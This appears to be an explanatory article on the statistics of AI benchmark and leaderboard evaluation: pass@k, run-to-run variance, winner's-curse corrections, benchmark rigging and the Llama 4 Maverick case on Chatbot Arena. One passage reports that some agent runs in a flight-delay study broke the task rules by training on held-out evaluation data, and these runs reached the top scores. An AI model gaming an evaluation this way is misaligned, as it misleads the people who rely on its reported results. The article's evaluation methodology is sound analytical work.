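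pass@1 = (1/N) · Σᵢ cᵢ/m

pass@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) · Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas give the share of all possible sets of k attempts, out of the m, that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). If a task has six successes in ten attempts, 4 of the 120 possible sets of three attempts contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 96.7% and pass^3 is 16.7%.

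The measures diverge quickly as k grows. For a single task with a 60% chance of success,

pass@8 = 1 − 0.4⁸ ≈ 99.9%

pass^8 = 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7%

The same agent could therefore appear nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the measure.

These two figures apply to a whole benchmark only if the agent has a 60% chance of success on each task. The table shows three benchmarks on which an agent averages 60%.

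| Chance of success | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 60% | 97.1% | 21.5% |
| Certain on 60% of the tasks, zero on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

For a given average success rate, pass@k is lower and pass^k is higher when the agent's success rate varies between tasks. Extra attempts don't raise pass@k on tasks the agent never solves, and they don't lower pass^k on tasks it always solves. The average alone is therefore not enough to calculate either measure. Evaluators have to run each task several times and record every result.

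*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that plans operations such as freight routes and staff schedules. The agent writes a program, and a hidden checker tests whether the resulting plan obeys the rules and is good enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in the Claude Code scaffold, attempted all 107 tasks three times. The table compares its results with those expected if all tasks were equally difficult, and adds two configurations from SWE-bench Verified.

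| Agent and tasks | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass@k if tasks were equal | pass^k | pass^k if tasks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, easy tasks | 3 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 78% | 21.9% | 6% |
| DeepSeek, medium tasks | 3 | 28.5% | 43.9% | 63% | 14.6% | 2% |
| DeepSeek, hard tasks | 3 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 36% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

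DeepSeek solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one of them in all three runs. The averages imply that it solved nine of the 11 only once. Someone who saw only its successes would greatly overestimate its ability on these tasks.

In the same data, DeepSeek succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 33 of the 107 tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 tasks, or 3.1 percentage points, for a full run. The top two agents on the leaderboard, based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 38 and 37 tasks in one run each. If they vary as much as DeepSeek, a one-task lead is no evidence that the GPT-5.4 agent is better.

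The true variation may be somewhat larger, because Li and colleagues chose one of the three runs for being closest to the result in their main table. Choosing a typical run tends to make the spread look smaller.

The table also shows that "best of five" could describe two scores 17 points apart. If DeepSWE's developer published the best of five full runs, the expected score would be about 36%. If the developer instead took the best attempt at each task, the same five runs would give 52.9%.

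### Equal best runs

Two agents can have the same best score and differ greatly in reliability. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use a browser to operate business software, and scores each agent by the weighted share of a task's checkpoints that it passes. In one task, which required processing an employee's expense claim in three applications, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus both reached a best score of 0.80. But Qwen's other two runs scored 0.70 and 0.10, so its average over the three runs was 0.53.

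Shi and colleagues conclude that equal best scores can hide different levels of reliability. Qwen's scores support this, but the paper reports only one run for Opus, and that run may have been lucky too. On the full benchmark of 106 tasks, Opus scored 43.2% and Qwen 29.9%, which is better evidence that the two agents differ.

A score of 0.80 means that some checkpoints failed, so neither agent completed the expense task. Under the usual definition, Qwen's pass@3 on this task would be zero. SaaS-Bench instead defines pass@k as the average of the best partial scores in k runs, which gives Qwen 0.80. Across the four models that Shi and colleagues ran three times, this measure rose by about 8 points from one run to three.

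### A claim that failed when its authors repeated the training

Variation can also arise before the evaluation begins. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent to stop making particular mistakes. In one such mistake, on a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent never clicked the filter for remote jobs but wrote that it was already on.

In an earlier draft of their paper, Sahu and Pandey claimed that training could not fix this kind of mistake and that the agent would need outside help at every step. They then trained the agent five times. In test situations where the agent should have clicked the filter, the five versions did so 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time. The average was 53%, compared with 5% before training, so they withdrew the claim. They also withdrew a claim about how much training data the method needs.

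A team that trained only once could have concluded that the method was useless or that it nearly solved the problem. Reporting the best of the five would have overstated the average by 33 points, far more than the point or two typical of repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified. In another test, Sahu and Pandey trained ten versions for their hardest case. The results seemed to fall into a successful group and a failed group, with about a 30% chance of failure. Ten results are too few to establish this (p = 0.07), but if there are two groups, the multiples for normally distributed scores do not apply.

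When Sahu and Pandey re-evaluated the same trained version, its score hardly changed, so repeating the evaluation would not have exposed the problem. The score may have been stable because their main measure is based on one action on a given screen, so small differences cannot build up. Most of the variation came from the choice of training data and from randomness in the training process. Showing that a training method works therefore requires repeating the training, while repeated runs of one finished agent are enough for a claim about that agent.

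### Choosing a result and ranking agents

A few runs are often enough to find a good result, even when they are far too few to show which agent is better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) demonstrates this on a single machine-learning task. The agent has to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. It trains the program on flights from 2005 and can measure its progress on an evaluation set of 100,000 flights from 2006. The researchers then score the finished program on a million other flights from 2006 that the agent never sees. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk of delay than a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scores 0.715.

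They combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. The agents' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation of a typical agent's runs (0.0107). When they compared two scaffolds with the same model on three runs each, the worse one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. By the formula for the number of runs, detecting even the largest difference between scaffolds on one model would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

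Choosing a program was much easier. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took sets of runs from the same agent, discarded any that had broken the task's rules, and kept the program with the best score on the evaluation set. The median score on the hidden flights was 0.7412 with one run, 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. The extra runs mainly protected against bad results, since going from one run to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076. They estimate that three runs cost about $2 and ten cost about $8.

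Choosing a program requires only an accurate score for each candidate. The flight data provide that, since random error in the hidden-set score is about a twentieth of the variation between runs. Ranking the agents is different because it requires an accurate average for each agent, which more precise program scores hardly improve.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, and the seven highest scores all came from these runs. Five of the ten trained on the evaluation set, which the agent was allowed to use only to measure progress and decide when to stop training. The other five used information from the batch of flights they were scoring. The best run that broke the rules scored 0.8293, while the best run that followed them scored 0.7695. About a quarter of all sets of ten runs from one agent would contain at least one violation, so a developer who kept only the highest score would often choose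 a program that broke the rules.

### When the best run is the right number

Reporting the best result is appropriate when the result itself is what matters and can be reliably checked. A company that needs one flight-delay program can ignore the worse ones. Scientific discovery is often similar. If an agent produces one correct proof in a hundred attempts, the proof is still correct, but the 99 failures matter to anyone who wants to know how likely the agent is to prove the next theorem. RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on machine-learning research, also reports the best of several attempts within a set time budget.

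A user needs a reliable checker to benefit from a high pass@k score. DeepSWE produced a working patch within five attempts on 52.9% of issues, but the benchmark's hidden tests identified which patches worked. A developer with a new bug may have no such tests. An LLM judge is a poor substitute because more attempts give a lenient judge more chances to accept a wrong answer, as in Zhou's experiment with 16 programs.

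For customer service, the best of several runs is usually the wrong score to report. A customer has one conversation with the agent, and an airline cannot try five cancellations and keep the best. pass@1 describes the average customer's experience, and pass^k is the chance that the agent handles the same request correctly k times in a row.

A developer who publishes a best result should also give the average and standard deviation. The developer should state how many attempts were made, including abandoned ones, and whether the best was chosen among full runs or separately for each task. For DeepSWE, a fair statement might read, "36.1%, the best of five full runs, with an average of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points." The reported cost should cover all five runs, because a user who wants the same result will probably have to pay for them too.

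The developer should also explain how it selected the winner, how it handled rule violations, and whether the published score comes from data not used in the selection. If the same noisy score is used to select the winner and then reported on the leaderboard, it will be too high on average. Retesting the winner on new data removes that bias, but the new data must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the result. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested their programs on a million flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original, and the advantage of choosing the best of three runs fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022.

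## Why the top score on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard is too high

The highest score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every developer runs its agent once and reports the result honestly. Suppose ten equally good agents would each fix 75% of bugs in the long run, and each attempts 500 of them. Chance pushes some scores above 75% and others below, and the luckiest agent tops the leaderboard. If the agents' results were independent, each score would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the highest of the ten scores would average about 78%.

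Economists call this the winner's curse. In 1971, E. C. Capen and colleagues described it in auctions for oil leases, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the oil. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size on SWE-bench Verified and 13 other benchmarks.

The top score is more inflated when the competing models are closer in ability. In one simulation, two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% each attempted 500 tasks. The winner's score averaged 51.5%, about 1.2 points above its true rate, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, the better model almost always won, and the average overstatement was less than 0.01 points.

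### Luck in the choice of tasks

An agent can also get lucky with the choice of tasks, which is separate from luck between runs. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those its designers could have included, and some samples suit a particular agent better than others.

Devstral 2's score on SWE-bench Verified in the nano-agent scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs on the same issues. If each run also used 500 newly drawn issues, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, because the choice of issues would contribute a standard deviation of about 1.9 points (1.1² + 1.9² ≈ 2.2²). Averaging a hundred runs on the same issues would remove nearly all of the variation between runs but none of the variation from the choice of issues.

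The top score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 79.2%, or 396 of the 500 issues. The count is correct, but the percentage overestimates how often the leading agent would fix similar bugs outside the benchmark, which is what most readers want to know.

### Ranking the entries again on fewer tasks

Drawing 500 new issues and testing every agent on them would be expensive. Xu and colleagues instead use a bootstrap, a technique that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

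1. Draw 268 issues at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
2. Score all 173 entries on the drawn issues and rank them.
3. Take the new leader's score on the drawn issues and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(268/500), or about 0.73.

With N tasks in the benchmark, m tasks in each resample and B resamples, the correction for first place is

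correction = √(m/N) · (1/B) · Σ_b (s*_b − s_b)

where s*_b is the score of resample b's leader on the m drawn tasks and s_b is the same entry's score on all N. The full score stands in for the entry's true ability, so the difference measures how much the leader gained from a lucky draw. The square root is necessary because scores on fewer tasks vary more, which exaggerates the gain. The same calculation gives a correction for second place, third place and so on.

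An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 issues instead of 268. When entries are equally good, it underestimates how much luck inflates the top score, because it treats the gaps between their observed scores as real. Suppose two equally good agents score 79% and 77% by chance. In resamples of 500 issues, the first agent still averages two points more, so it comes out ahead too often. A larger benchmark doesn't solve this, because chance gaps and the variation between resamples shrink at the same rate. Drawing fewer issues makes the variation larger relative to the gap, so the agents switch order more often, as they would on a new benchmark.

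Drawing very few issues also makes real differences disappear. In the simulation with true rates of 50% and 60%, there was almost nothing to correct, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points on average, and 0.82 with much smaller resamples.

The proof that the method works requires m to become a negligible share of N as the benchmark grows, but 268 is more than half of 500. Xu and colleagues chose this size, which is N to the power 0.9, rounded down, as a compromise. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place is 1.12 points with 268 issues and 1.91 points with 12. Their choice gave the smallest correction of the six sizes they tried on every benchmark, so the published corrections are conservative if the top entries really are close.

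### Thirteen entries in the top group

Two entries tied for first place. The method gives corrections of 1.12 points for first place and about 0.68 for second, so each tied entry receives the average, 0.90.

| Position | Entry | Score | Corrected score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
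| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | Three tied entries | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 or 3–16 |

The order is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. An entry's 80% rank interval runs from the rank where its cumulative share of resamples reaches 10% to the rank where it reaches 90%.

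Xu and colleagues then sort the entries into tiers. They start with the leader and add entries in order of score as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one position. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place. The benchmark's 500 issues are too few to put these 13 in a reliable order, though some may still be better than others. With 95% intervals, the top tier would have 24 entries. Xu and colleagues propose publishing the corrections, rank intervals and tiers alongside the ordinary leaderboard in a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER).

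The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four issues. Seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.90-point correction. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new record should beat the old one by more than the winner's curse. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not show that the seven improvements were illusory. The old record was probably too high as well, so some of the overstatement cancels out when the two are compared. The correction is also based on the 173 entries of February 2026, and fewer entries were competing when developers set most of those records.

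### Larger corrections on smaller benchmarks

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from about 0.1 to 3.9 points and exceeded one point on seven. Twelve benchmarks had more than one entry in the top tier. The table shows eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 |
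| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 71.17% | 9 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21% | 82.01% | 5 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83% | 77.29% | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |

The two largest corrections are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The telecom leader was far enough ahead to need hardly any correction.

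AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench v2 both use LLM judges, which compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, while on WildBench GPT-4o marks answers with the help of a checklist. The small corrections to their top scores mean only that the choice of tasks added little to those scores. The correction method takes the judge's verdicts as given, so a lenient judge could still have raised every score on a leaderboard by far more than half a point.

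Adding tasks reduces the winner's curse, but slowly. If the top entries are equally good, the overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a target of ε points requires roughly

N ≥ (δ/ε)²

tasks, where δ is the present overstatement multiplied by the square root of the present number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, δ is 1.12 × √500, or about 25. Getting the overstatement below 1 point would take about 630 issues, and getting it below 0.5 points about 2,500. These figures assume that the new issues resemble the old ones and that the entries stay the same.

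### Two checks of the correction

Xu and colleagues first checked the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks into random halves. They used one half to rank the entries and calculate the correction, then scored the same entries on the other half. They repeated this 200 times for each benchmark. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73.

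The correction did poorly in some cases, which the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the winner's average error from 1.96 points to 0.18, but second place went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 too low. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after correction, while on τ²-bench's airline tasks the method subtracted 1.6 points too much. Large errors are unsurprising when a 50-task benchmark is split in half, because each half has only 25 tasks.

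The other check was a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which every entry's true success rate was known. Across 100 simulated leaderboards, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this excess to 0.21 points, and the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46.

The corrected 78.3% is a better estimate than 79.2%, but it could easily be a point or two off. In the same simulation, removing the average error reduced the typical error of the winner's score (the root mean square) only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.

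### What the correction leaves out

The method assumes the tasks are independent draws from a larger population. But SWE-bench Verified takes its issues from only 12 software projects, and an agent that handles one project's code well may do well on all of its issues. When Xu and colleagues let all the issues from a project vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed (1.16 points), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. With so few projects, this is a stress test rather than a better estimate, but it suggests that the size of the top tier is much less certain than the correction. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which fall into three categories, a similar test raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

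The method also assumes a fixed set of entries. But developers decide whether to submit after seeing how well their agent did, and some adjust it to the benchmark and submit again. The data don't show whether a developer submitted its only run or the best of five, or whether a company tested many private versions and published only one.

Resampling doesn't correct scoring errors. If a faulty test rejects a good patch, or a judge accepts a bad one, every resample that includes the task repeats the mistake. Resampling also keeps any advantage an agent gained from seeing a task's solution during training. The correction could therefore account exactly for luck and still leave a score that is many points too high.

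The calculation uses existing results, so it requires no new runs or calls to a judge. However, it does require each entry's result on every task, which some leaderboards do not publish.

### Rank bands and minimum votes

Other leaderboards could show uncertainty without correcting the scores. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe an arena that their company runs for computer-use agents. A user submits a task, two agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual desktops, and people choose the better result without knowing which agent produced it. The arena converts these votes into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning ten times as often as losing.

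The arena calculates a band of plausible ranks for each agent. It draws a random rating for every agent from a normal distribution centred on the agent's published rating, with a standard deviation equal to that rating's standard error, and ranks the agents by these draws. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of each agent's ranks as its band. In an invented example with five agents and 211 votes, the leader has a rating of 1140 and a band of 1 to 2, while the runner-up has a rating of 1050 and a band of 1 to 3.

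The bands show that the order is uncertain, but they don't change the leader's rating of 1140, so any winner's curse in it remains. Because the random draws start from the observed ratings, the method also assumes that the observed gaps are real, much as the ordinary bootstrap does.

CoArena shows a provisional rating, labelled as such, until an agent has taken part in 30 rated comparisons, and only then shows its fitted rating. Thirty is a low threshold. If two agents had met only each other, 30 times, the 95% interval for the difference between their ratings would extend at least 124 Elo points either way. An agent with a 124-point lead is expected to win about two-thirds of comparisons, so an agent that had just qualified could look much better than an equal rival.

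The other rule is that CoArena publishes no interval unless it has more judges than agents, so five agents need at least six judges. One person's votes share that person's preferences, so 211 votes from three people carry less information than 211 votes from 211 people. CoArena's intervals allow for this by grouping the votes by judge, but with too few judges the calculation could produce an interval that is far too narrow. Benchmarks with LLM judges could use a similar rule, since thousands of verdicts from a panel of three models still come from only three judges.

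Because the votes are relative, an agent could lead the board even if people rejected most of its work. A judge can declare both results unacceptable, but this counts as a tie in the rating. Kovuru and Jannu's figures are all illustrative, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rules work in practice.

### Leading by training on a few datasets

The winner's curse requires no manipulation, but developers can also rig a leaderboard, and how easily they can do so depends partly on how it combines scores. Many leaderboards combine several datasets into one ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) analyse the rigging of such rankings with social choice theory, the study of voting rules. They treat each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training a model on a dataset's test questions amounts to bribing a voter. They then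 calculate the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first.

Under the mean, the best strategy is to choose the datasets with the most room for improvement. If there are M datasets and the model's average is Δ below the leader's, the answer is the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ M · Δ

where the Gs are the possible gains on each dataset, from largest to smallest. Suppose a model averages 70% on ten datasets and the leader averages 75%. The model needs 50 more points in total. If it scored 40% on one dataset, training on that dataset alone could add 60 points and put it first.

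Under the median, a large gain on one dataset counts no more than a small one. The developer has to raise about half of the model's scores to the leader's median, so a model that already reaches it on three of the ten datasets would need to reach it on two more.

Gordienko and colleagues also examined two rules that compare models with each other. Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat every rival on at least half of the datasets. Under mean win rate, a model's score is the share of models it matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. They applied all four rules to existing results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many datasets the median model would have to target.

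| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Replacing the mean with the median would make rigging harder on MMLU but slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard. Mean win rate is the hardest to rig on both, because a model has to overtake other models on many datasets.

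These numbers are for a typical model, and a strong one needs to train on fewer datasets to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could take first place in a ranking by mean score by training on five subjects or fewer, although with only 22 models the 95% interval runs from 0% to 32%. Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% and lowers no other score. Real training may achieve less, so a developer might need more datasets than the table shows. Neither benchmark tests agents, and SWE-bench Verified reports a single success rate, so the results do not apply to it directly.

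Mean win rate best resists deliberate rigging, but it may add to the winner's curse by giving more weight to chance. When many models have nearly equal scores on a dataset, a tiny difference can move a model past dozens of rivals. HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, used mean win rate at first but chose the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025. Its developers cited this sensitivity to small differences and the fact that a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

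## Chatbot Arena and the publication of the best of many private entries

Chatbot Arena's main ranking is based on human votes for chat models and involves no agents or LLM judges, but it is a well-documented case of a developer testing many private entries and publishing only one. It also shows how presentation can affect a ranking. Its matches are public, so a researcher had language models rejudge thousands of them to measure how much a developer gains by picking the best result and how much averaging reduces that gain.

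A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site began in 2023 as an academic project. Its operators, first known as LMSYS, later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. They now rank agents too, partly by how reliably the agents use the command line, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### From votes to Elo points

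Arena ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If models A and B have the ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A (leaving ties aside) is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of the time, a 56-point lead to 58.0%, and a 100-point lead to 64.0%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1417 is uninformative without other models' ratings.

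The original Elo system updates ratings after every match. The Arena now uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes the same relation between ratings and votes but fits all the ratings to all the votes at once. The fit assumes the votes on each model are a fair sample. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out that this assumption fails when a developer collects votes on several versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating.

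### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable version came 32nd when Arena's operators tested it.

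The operators also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Singh and colleagues then reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on the Arena in March 2025, just before the release. Meta had tested another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had tested 10 between January and March. The researchers got these counts from about 5,800 matches they scraped from the site. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard. They had no access to the private ratings, so they could not check whether the published version had the highest rating of the 27.

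Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article notes that the Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He said users saw uneven quality because services had not yet set up the model properly.

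In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun was openly critical of Meta by then, but his account fits the use of a special version for the Arena.

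The released model may have been stronger than 32nd place suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release on an index built from other benchmarks. The two rankings cover different models, so the positions are not directly comparable.

### Luck and real differences between variants

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains from testing many variants, but their results are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain in the original plot depended entirely on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical entries with 3,000 votes each scored only about 11 points too high.

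Luck matters more when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, to the Arena twice without telling the operators that the entries were identical. The ratings were 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap; each rating had a margin of about 21 points either way. But a developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise.

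But private variants are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators defend choosing between such versions as legitimate, arguing that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, and the random error in each measured rating has a standard deviation of σ. If E_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, the variant with the highest measured rating will on average exceed the variants' mean by

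real advantage = E_K · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

luck = E_K · σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

For 27 variants, E_K is about 2.0. With τ = 15 and σ = 5, the winner's measured rating is about 32 points above the mean, and only 3 of those points come from luck. Fresh votes would remove those 3 points but leave the other 29 or so, because voters do prefer that variant.

This supports the operators' claim that a large gain requires a model that voters like better. But voters may like a model for its style rather than the quality of its work, and a better model does not help users if the developer releases a different one. Luck cannot plausibly explain Maverick's fall from second to 32nd place, since even a 38-point gap in the Aya experiment spanned only nine models. Most of the fall must come from differences between the experimental and released versions.

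### What the operators changed

The operators' first public reply to the study emphasised that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this does not address the study's point. A developer can still look at all the private ratings first and then release the variant that did best.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. Its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test models under them. Cohere itself had tested nine models in early 2025, including models for image tasks. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

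LMArena's policy, published in September 2025, lets every developer test multiple variants, subject to the site's capacity. LMArena shares the results privately with the developer. If the developer releases one of the tested models, its rating is preliminary until the site collects enough fresh votes.

The policy does not specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count. If they do, fresh votes reduce the excess due to luck but don't remove it. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after another 2,000. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the excess on average, but the new rating would at first have a wider margin of error.

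Rules that Arena last updated in April 2026 address the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer that wants a leaderboard rating before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two versions differ, or if the model is not public within two weeks of the score's release, the operators remove it until they can evaluate it again. These rules would have kept Meta from advertising the rating of one version of Maverick while releasing another, but not from testing 27 variants and releasing the one that voters liked best.

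### Style control

The Arena already had a partial defence against entries tuned to please voters. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which adjusts the ratings for an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

The method adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model. For a match between A and B,

ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄

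Each β is a model's strength, each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on voters. The regression estimates all the βs and γs together from the votes. Suppose one model's answers are always longer than its opponents', by enough to raise its odds of winning by 25%. Without style control, the model would gain 400 · log₁₀(1.25), or about 39 Elo points, from length alone. Style control attributes that advantage to γ₁ and excludes it from the model's rating.

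With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd, so the four features explain only a small part of the difference between them. The rest could come from better content or from kinds of style that the method does not measure, such as emoticons, flattery or a confident tone.

The adjustment can also remove too much. An answer may be longer because it is more complete, and the regression cannot separate useful detail from padding. It also estimates one average effect for length, although voters may want a long essay but a short answer to a simple factual question. LMSYS described the method as a first step. The method does not check whether an answer is correct, so a concise and confident error can still win votes.

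### Judging the same matches with language models

When LLM judges replace the voters, the choice of judge and prompt gives a developer more noise to exploit. Solomon Messing measured this with 4,676 Arena matches in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three LLM judges assessed each match with five differently worded prompts, giving 15 combinations of judge and prompt.

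Messing then estimated how many Elo points a developer would gain on average by submitting 27 variants and publishing only the highest rating. The first column of results is based on the matches in the study, a median of 163 per model. The second is a projection for 3,464 votes per model, the median for new models on the live leaderboard.

| How the matches are scored | Gain with the study's matches | Gain with 3,464 votes per model |
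|---|---|---|
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| One judge, average of five prompts | 46 | not given |
| Average of three judges, one prompt | 46 | not given |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 | 7 |
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |

The projected 10 points for human votes is close to the operators' estimate of 11 points for 50 entries. The operators' figure for pure luck therefore holds up for a leaderboard with thousands of human votes per model, but it would not hold up for one that used a single LLM judge whose settings could differ between entries.

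The gain with one judge and one prompt persists because extra matches reduce only one of its two sources:

gain = E_K · √(c² + s²/n)

Here s²/n is the variance from the choice of matches, which shrinks as the number of matches n grows, and c² is the variance between combinations of judge and prompt. A judge that overrates a model by 20 points will still overrate it by about 20 points after a million matches. The published gains of 56 and 41 points imply that the variance between judge and prompt combinations alone produces a gain of about 40 points, so even unlimited matches would hardly reduce the gain below 41 points.

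The gains for human votes and for the full average fall much faster. Going from 163 matches to 3,464 should shrink pure sampling noise to about 0.22 times its original size (√(163/3,464)), and both gains shrink by almost exactly this factor. The full average includes all 15 combinations of judge and prompt, so a developer has none to choose.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. In Messing's simulation, intervals based on one judge and one prompt were roughly reliable with 100 matches per model. With 2,000 matches, the 95% intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

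### What averaging protects against

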